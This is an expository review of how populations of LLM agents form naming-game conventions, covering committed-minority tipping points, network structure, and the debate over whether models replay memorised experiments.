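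If a committed minority flips the convention, that is good evidence that agents respond to their partners, since a fixed preference would not change because a few agents used another label. It is not evidence that the agents recognise a new majority or weigh the advantages of joining it. The convention can flip if agents simply switch labels after failing to match a partner, and a researcher can detect that habit by testing one agent. If the minority size needed for a flip is well above zero, the agents use more of their memory than the last interaction, or they favour the established label.

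De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, show how far single-agent measurements can go, although their game is about opinions and not names. The script tells a randomly chosen agent what all the others think and asks which of two opinions it supports. Agents have no memory and earn nothing for agreeing. De Marzo and colleagues fitted each agent's answers with

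log-odds of the first opinion = 2β(m + h),

where m is the first opinion's lead as a share of the population, β is the strength of conformity and h is the agent's own bias. From β and h alone they predicted how many stubborn agents it would take to tip a population, and across nine models the observed tipping points were close to the predictions on average. In a naming game, the complete choice rule should serve the same purpose.

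### The gap between the two directions

If the choice rule is neutral between the labels, displacing either one takes the same number of committed agents. Any real gap between the two thresholds must therefore come from a preference in the rule. Memory and stubbornness raise both thresholds, while a preference raises one and lowers the other, so the gap is a better measure of preference than either threshold alone.

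*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* measured both directions for four models under identical conditions, with 10,000 agents, a window of five interactions and eleven word pairs. The researchers ran 200 simulations for each share of committed agents and defined the critical mass as the smallest share that flipped the convention in at least half of the simulations. The medians below are for well-mixed populations and exclude words that collapsed by themselves.

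| Model | Needed to displace the strong word | Needed to displace the weak word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |

Differences in population size or memory can't explain this variation, so it must come from how the models choose words. With both QwQ and Llama 3.1, overturning the strong word takes a larger committed minority than overturning the weak one, and the difference is similar for the two models. But QwQ agents require a much larger minority for either word, whereas a very small minority can get Llama agents to abandon the weak one. For Phi-4 agents, the minority needed is about the same whichever word is established.

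The strong word, which is the one that wins from empty memories, was harder to displace in 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, tied in four, and easier to displace in six. The six reversals are possible because a new population passes through short and mixed histories, while a challenge to a convention starts from full memories containing a single label. Running the game from empty memories can therefore give a misleading idea of which convention is more secure.

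### Where the committed agents sit

The choice of which agents are committed can make a large difference on a network, though it makes none in a well-mixed population. The same study placed the committed agents among the best-connected agents, among the least connected, or at random, on the hub network and the nearly even network described earlier. The table gives the median critical mass over all models, word pairs and directions.

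| Placement | Hub network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

This order held in every condition. On the hub network, a minority placed at random had to be six times as large as one placed at the hubs to overturn the convention. In 27 conditions, committed agents had to make up at least 95% of the population, and in seven of those, the convention changed only when every agent was committed.

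On the hub network, most of the effect of placement seems to come from how often ordinary agents meet committed ones. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 partners each, against an average of 8.6, so they fill roughly 16% of all the places in interactions. The least-connected 35% have about four partners each and fill roughly 17%, while a random 16% of agents fills 16%. The three medians are therefore very different shares of the population but correspond to almost the same amount of contact.

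Even with random placement, the structure of the network also affects the threshold. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, conventions were easier to overturn on sparse networks than in well-mixed populations. Phi-4's median threshold for strong words fell from 28.8% to 12.8% when each agent had four fixed partners, but Llama 3.1's rose from 23.7% to 30.7%. A threshold measured in a well-mixed population can therefore be too high or too low for agents that keep meeting the same partners.

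### Removing the minority again

A population that uses the new label while committed agents are present may not keep it after they leave. De Marzo and colleagues tested this in their opinion game by removing the committed agents. With Gemma 3 27B and a pair of opinions about gender, 35 committed agents shifted a population of 50 ordinary agents, which stayed in its new state after the removal. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 committed agents had only a temporary effect, and the population returned to its original opinion because the ordinary agents' own bias was too strong.

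The same step would clarify the results with Q and M. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations keep either label if left alone, so a population converted by five committed agents would probably stay converted after the agents left. Llama 3.1 populations can't stay on Q by themselves. Ten committed agents can convert one to Q, but it would most likely return to M once they left. If so, the 42% in the table is the share needed to keep the population on Q while the minority is present.

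## Testing whether the models are replaying a known experiment

A committed minority can flip a convention only if the other agents respond to their partners, but those agents may have learned how to respond from published accounts of the same kind of game. A large model's training data probably contains many descriptions of games in which players score points for matching their partners and end up agreeing. A population of models might agree because each agent recognises the game and copies the players in those descriptions.

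### The case for data leakage

Barrie and Törnberg raised this objection in May 2025, the month in which the original experiment appeared in *Science Advances*. Their argument has four steps:

1. The training data of language models includes research on coordination games.
2. The prompt states the payoffs, and the payoffs are what make something a coordination game.
3. A model that recognises the game may know what players usually do and how such games usually end.
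4. The experimenter sees only which labels the agents pick. Agents that work out a convention together could leave the same record as agents that act out what they have read.

In this sense, they call emergent behavior and data leakage "observationally equivalent". They doubt that disguising the labels would help. If an experimenter replaces the letters with unusual Unicode characters, the prompt still contains the payoffs of 100 points for matching and a 50-point loss for mismatching. Deleting the payoffs would also delete the agents' stated reason to match.

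In the abstract they posted in May, Barrie and Törnberg claim that the results are "better explained by data leakage", because the models reproduce conventions they encountered in training. In the body of the paper, they say only that this may be happening. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because if two explanations fit the results equally well, the results are not evidence for one over the other.

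The stronger claim also cannot be true of the labels. Llama 3.1 could not have learned that "hsa1P6" beats "XtmT2C" from text written before the experiment. At most, it could have read about how players behave. This argument is weaker for newer models, because the experiment has been public since a preprint of October 2024, and the published results include the finding that M usually beats Q. A new experiment should therefore use labels that no published naming game has used.

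### Asking the models what they recognise

Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules from the original prompt and asked each one three questions, ten times each: whether the set-up reminded it of any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades by hand.

Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a label that had just succeeded. A smaller number, though still many, predicted how the game would end. GPT-4.1 predicted that players would "lock in" to their first success. It described a repeated coordination game but did not use the term "naming game".

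Barrie and Törnberg write that the models in the original experiment were among those that recognised the game. However, their list includes only one of the four original models, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. It has a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and omits Llama 2 and the large Llama 3.1.

The answers are also weak evidence of memory. Someone who had never heard of game theory could work out from the payoffs that it makes sense to repeat a successful choice. The first question prompts the model to name a theory, and the third presupposes that the game converges. And the test does not establish that a model uses this knowledge when it plays. In the original experiment, the six-token limit on answers left the model no room to write down an analysis.

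Recognition is common outside naming games too. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 social simulations with language models. In its September 2026 version, six recent models correctly inferred the purpose of a simulation from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. The figure was 50.8% in a pilot with 39 papers and older models. The audit attributes the increase to more capable models, although the two samples of studies also differ.

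The recognition rate for coordination games was about 63%, but this category has only eight studies, and the percentages suggest that the models could be tested on only five of them. A model could also infer an experiment's purpose without remembering the experiment, because a prompt that rewards two players for matching makes its purpose fairly plain to a careful reader.

### The reply

In their June 2025 reply, Ashery and colleagues agree that contamination is a serious problem in this kind of research and say they chose a coordination game partly to limit it. In early 2024, they had informally tried the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Most models' explanations cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. That literature describes a typical human result, whereas research on naming games does not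 specify which label should win.

This rules out recall of a winning label, but not other effects of training. The reply describes collective bias as non-deterministic, meaning that populations do not always settle on the same convention. That is true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 populations settled on M in all 40 runs, so something in those models other than recall of a published result favoured M.

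All eight models that Ashery and colleagues questioned assumed a single opponent. The "global convergence" in GPT-4.1's earlier answer also refers to two players settling on the same choice. Since most research on naming games is about populations, Ashery and colleagues conclude that the models are not relying on that research.

However, the prompt describes a single partner, so the answers may show only that the models read the prompt correctly. A model could also have learned how to play from the plentiful research on two players who repeat a coordination game.

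The reply then argues, against the critics, that the recited strategy would not lead the population to agree. If agents picked F or Q at random until their first match and then never changed, roughly half would end up with each label, and about half of all later meetings would fail. The Llama 3.1 agents clearly did not play this way. After a success followed by a failure, they switched labels about 89% of the time.

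But GPT-4.1 gave its advice for a game with one partner. If that partner used F last time and uses Q now, an agent that wants to match has good reason to switch to Q. An agent that gives up a successful label after a mismatch may therefore know the standard advice and be applying it to a partner who seems to have changed labels.

Finally, Ashery and colleagues point to the committed minorities that overturned conventions and to the Llama 3.1 populations that abandoned Q without any challenge. Agents following a script towards a fixed label would have ignored the minority, and no published account of the game describes a population spontaneously giving up its convention. Both results are evidence against the idea that the models replay a whole experiment, but not against the idea that each agent learned from its training data how to respond to a match or a mismatch.

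### How a remembered rule could produce agreement

Agents can reach agreement by following a rule that does not mention a population. Suppose each agent plays the label that most of its last three partners played. This is a form of fictitious play, and a model could easily have read about it. If a share x of the population plays F, at least two of an agent's last three partners played F with probability

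3x² − 2x³.

When x is 60%, this is about 65%, which is the share playing F once every agent has met three new partners. Repeating the calculation gives 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%. The population settles on whichever label happened to get ahead, even though the agents know nothing about the group and could all believe that they have only one partner.

If there are two labels and agents always repeat their label after a success and switch after a failure, two agents that mismatch simply swap labels, so the number of agents using each label never changes. The population can agree only if agents sometimes depart from this rule or consider more than the last interaction, as Llama 3.1 agents do.

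*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* simulates agents that follow a fixed, local choice rule extracted from a model. These agents cannot recognise an experiment or plan for an outcome, but nearly all of their populations agree, which shows that such rules are sufficient for agreement in practice. The rule may still contain habits that the model picked up from reading about games.

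So two different things could be recalled, a result or a way of responding, and the evidence bears on them very differently:

| Observation | Recall of a result | Recall of a way of responding |
|---|---|---|
| A committed minority flips the convention | Does not explain it | Could explain it |
| Agreement disappears when the script hides the partners' labels, as Saab and Abdallah found | Does not explain it | Could explain it |
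| The same GPT-4o choice rule usually leads to "she" in a well-mixed population and "he" on a sparse network | Does not explain it | Could explain it |
| Llama 3.1 populations abandon Q but keep M | Does not explain it | Explains it only if the agents also react differently to the two letters |

The models may therefore recall the rule but still reach consensus by interacting. Neither side's evidence in the 2025 exchange rules this out. Barrie and Törnberg showed that models can describe the game, but models that can do so could still need interaction to reach a consensus. The outcome does depend on interaction, as Ashery and colleagues showed, but the agents could still have learned their habits from the literature.

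Whether such a consensus counts as a norm depends on the definition. Anagnou and Salge call a pattern an "emulated regularity" if a group displays it but some other community maintained it, such as the people whose behavior the training data records. In their view, a pattern can still be a norm when the agents' motives come from training, provided that the agents' reactions to one another sustain it or did so earlier in the same group. Lewis's definition of convention likewise does not depend on where people learned to follow precedent.

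Where the rule came from matters more when researchers use models as stand-ins for people. If models agree because their training data describes people agreeing, their agreement is not new evidence about people. A researcher who wants to know how deployed agents will behave can worry less about this, since the agents will follow the same rule wherever they learned it.

### Varying what the model recognises

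If recognition drives behavior, models that recognize the game should play differently from models that do not. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study in which Martin Orne found this pattern in people. An effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

Bin Tareaf looked for a similar pattern in the five SILICA experiments by asking the models whether they recognised each experiment and comparing their answers with measures of their behaviour. Recognition predicted none of these measures.

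This counts against a simple version of the leakage argument, in which a model reproduces a result because it can name the experiment. But SILICA has only twelve models, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. In the naming game, ten of the twelve formed conventions in most runs, which leaves little variation for recognition to predict. A model's answer to a direct question also may not show what influences its choices. The model might follow a familiar pattern without naming it, or name the game correctly without this affecting how it plays.

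Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing a model with itself. They could extract its choice rule with and without a sentence in the prompt such as "This is a naming game". If the probabilities changed, knowledge of the game could affect play. If they did not, either the model had already recognised the game or recognition made no difference. To help separate these possibilities, the prompt could falsely say that players in this well-known experiment usually abandon a label after it succeeds. An agent that relies on what it knows about experiments should then repeat successful labels less often, while one that relies on the payoffs should not. A change would still show only that such knowledge can influence the model when the prompt supplies it, which the ordinary prompt doesn't.

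A new cover story does the opposite and makes the game harder to recognise. SILICA includes two versions of its experiments that keep the same structure but change the story. The naming game could become a problem about two technicians who have to set their radios to the same channel. Barrie and Törnberg's objection applies here too, because a model can still recognise the game from its payoffs. Researchers learn most from the new story if they also ask the model what it recognises. If the story makes models much less likely to recognise the game but they still follow the same choice rule, recognition probably did not cause the behaviour.

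New objects and new words do not disguise the structure of the game. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents used invented "alien" words to name five objects unlike anything in the model's training data. Many words appeared early on and most rounds failed, but by the end of 200 rounds the agents shared one word for each object. They could not have read those words anywhere, but the game still went from many competing words to one, as papers on naming games have described for decades.

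### Payoffs that reward mismatching

A more demanding test changes the payoffs so that the familiar behavior loses points. In a naming game, the simplest way to do this is to reward mismatches and penalize matches. Suppose there are only two labels and an agent has just played F. The table shows what it plays next under three simple rules.

| How the agent chooses | Matching pays: after meeting Q | Matching pays: after meeting F | Mismatching pays: after meeting Q | Mismatching pays: after meeting F |
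|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what earned points, otherwise switches | Q | F | F | Q |
| Copies its partner | Q | F | Q | F |
| Always prefers F | F | F | F | F |

Under the usual payoffs, an agent that follows the points is indistinguishable from one that copies its partner. Once mismatching pays, they make opposite choices. The populations also behave differently. If a share x of agents plays F and everyone follows the points, two F players meet with probability x² and both switch, while two Q players meet with probability (1 − x)² and both switch the other way. Mismatched agents keep their labels. The number playing F therefore changes by an average of

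2(1 − x)² − 2x² = 2(1 − 2x)

per interaction. When 75% play F, it falls by one per interaction on average, and the population moves back towards an even split. Agents that respond to these payoffs should not form a convention.

SILICA includes this variant, with ten names instead of two. Agents picking at random would then earn points in 90% of their interactions, so they could do well without coordination. Bin Tareaf reports that convention formation "is not reversed when the payoffs reward mismatching". This probably means that populations still tended to settle on one name, even though matching earned them fewer points. The statement doesn't include the number of models or runs, so it is hard to know how general the result is.

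If that reading is right, the result counts against the claim that SILICA's agents form conventions because matching is rewarded. They might be copying their partners, following a shared preference for a name, or replaying a familiar game without adjusting to the changed payoffs. SILICA's agents are known to share such a preference, since most of them settled on the same name even when each saw the list in its own order. The mismatch variant therefore cannot identify recall of a known game as the cause.

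If the models had stopped converging, that would not have ruled out recall either. Researchers have published many games in which players do better by choosing differently from each other, and the models might have recognised one of those.

### How SILICA grades the result

SILICA assigns each finding to one of three tiers:

| Tier | What a finding needs |
|---|---|
| 1, exploratory | It holds in at least one model with the standard prompt |
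| 2, robust | It also keeps its direction in at least 80% of prompt variations, in at least three model families, and does not reverse when the payoffs change |
| 3, transferable | It also matches human data within a set margin, and the transcripts are consistent with how people reach the result |

Convention formation is the only finding to reach Tier 2, with seven models from three families meeting the stability requirement. No finding reached Tier 3. Bin Tareaf publicly deposited the analysis plan about three hours before the first run, but the plan did not include the tiers.

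The payoff requirement rewards the wrong behavior in convention formation, though it makes sense for findings that should hold whatever the payoffs are. Agents that form conventions in order to score should stop when mismatches score points, but SILICA's rule would count this against them and pass a population that kept forming conventions. The Tier 2 grade is therefore good evidence that convention formation survives many changes to the prompt, but not that the agents understand what the convention is for.

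### What a decisive payoff test looks like

SILICA's ultimatum game distinguishes the explanations much better. In the standard game, people often reject offers below about a third of the total, even though they then get nothing. In SILICA's variant, a player who rejects an offer receives 40 points. A player who follows the payoffs should therefore reject offers below 40, such as 37, while one who repeats the human pattern should accept offers a little above 30. Only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish the two, because both players would reject lower offers and accept higher ones.

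At first, another copy of the same model made the offers, and seven of the nine models tested never received one in that range. Bin Tareaf then gave every model a fixed series of offers. Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill, the one trained to reason, switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point. It rejected offers from 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

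Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised human threshold, which is possible, but the model had no such threshold in the ordinary game, where the human pattern should have been easiest to recall. It may instead have responded to the new payoff and misjudged the cutoff by a few points.

A naming game needs similar cases, in which the familiar move differs from the move that scores best. For example, a match could score only if its label differs from that of the players' previous match. After a match on F, a player following this rule should switch to Q, whereas the advice GPT-4.1 gave Barrie and Törnberg would be to stay with F. Researchers could present this history to a single agent thousands of times, without running a population. No published naming game appears to have used such a rule.

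### Games that the models have not seen

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game, but they point out that researchers must also be able to learn something of interest about human behavior from it. A coordination game without recognisable coordination payoffs may no longer test convention formation.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) describes how such a study might work but does not run one. Teo argues that models retrieve the solutions of well-known games from their training data, whereas people work them out imperfectly. In a new game, models would also have to work out an answer, and their errors should differ from people's. Before testing, researchers would search large public collections of training text, including web pages, research papers and course materials, to confirm that the game's payoffs and names do not appear there. Committing to this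 search in advance prevents researchers from blaming contamination only when they dislike a result.

Searching for earlier text about the game is useful, but it can't settle whether the models are replaying a known experiment. Companies don't publish the full training data of most leading models, and a game with new details can still have a familiar structure. A search for the label "fmhja" would find nothing from before the experiment, yet the model would still have been trained on descriptions of games that reward matching.

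Teo also proposes presenting a game in at least five different wordings, reasoning that recalled behavior should vary with the wording more than human behavior does. By this standard, the SILICA population of Phi-3 agents that stopped forming conventions when a description was changed to a table would appear to be relying on recall. But a model can also be sensitive to wording because it reasons poorly, and a model that recalls a simple rule might apply it under any wording.

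Another of Teo's tests measures whether a player's choice depends on its previous choice after controlling for the state of the game. Teo expects this dependence in people but not in models playing familiar games. The test is hard to apply to a naming game because the history is the state of the game, and any sensible player responds to it. Teo's theory also assumes that a game has a standard solution to retrieve, but a naming game has as many solutions as labels.

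### Separating interaction from what training supplied

Statistical models can measure how strongly agents respond to one another, provided that partners and prior preferences sometimes pull in different directions. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents discuss twelve topics over five rounds, and measured each agent's opinion from −2 to +2 after every round. Leaving out two smaller biases and the weakening of all effects over time, their model is

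change in opinion = α(partner's opinion − own opinion) + β(default opinion − own opinion),

where α is the strength of interaction and β is the pull of the opinion that training gave the model. Take an agent at 0 with a partner at +2 and a default of −1. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.3, the partner pulls it up by 0.4 and the default pulls it down by 0.3. If the default were also +2, both would pull upwards, and a single discussion could not show which was responsible. Brockers and colleagues therefore started the discussions from every combination of opinions.

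The default opinion generally had the most influence, followed by interaction. For the two most capable of the six models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, interaction tended to have more influence than the default, partly because these models had small biases.

This method could separate a naming-game agent's response to its partners from its preference for a label. It would not settle the dispute about leakage, because α also comes from training. A large α could reflect general habits of conversation or training text about people who influence one another.

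To find out whether a model is replaying a known experiment, researchers have to look inside it or change what it learned. Barrie and Törnberg suggest two ways of looking for signs of memorisation. One is to measure how well the model predicts the text of the prompt, since models usually predict memorised text very well. The other uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Finding a feature that responds to coordination games would only confirm that the model recognises them. Researchers would then have to suppress the feature and extract the choice rule again. If the agent still repeated successful choices and switched after failures, that behaviour would not depend on the feature. No published naming-game study appears to have done this.

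Changing the models' training is a more direct test. Brockers and colleagues trained five versions of the model Mixtral on messages about climate change, each with a different level of agreement. The opinion the agents moved towards in discussion shifted accordingly. A similar experiment could train two copies of one model on invented research papers, one on papers reporting that players in naming games agree and the other on papers reporting that they split into camps. If the two copies then played differently, this would show that texts about the experiment can shape how a model plays it.

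The two versions of Llama 3.1 offer a rough comparison because the instruction-tuned version starts from the base version, so both were trained on whatever the original data contains about coordination games. Only the tuned model reliably repeated its choice after a success and switched after a failure. The base model barely reacted to either. Exposure to the literature was evidently not enough to produce this behavior with this prompt. The tuning may have taught the behavior, or it may have taught the model to apply what it had already learned, since a base model is not trained to treat a prompt as a task.

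Barrie and Törnberg regard strict control over the training data as the only full remedy. That would mean training two models that differ only in that one's training data excludes research on games. The models would not have to be very large, since SILICA's Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters forms conventions in every run. Deciding what to remove is harder, because stories, emails and forum posts are full of people who adopt each other's words and return to whatever worked last time. A model could learn to do the same from them without reading about a naming game.
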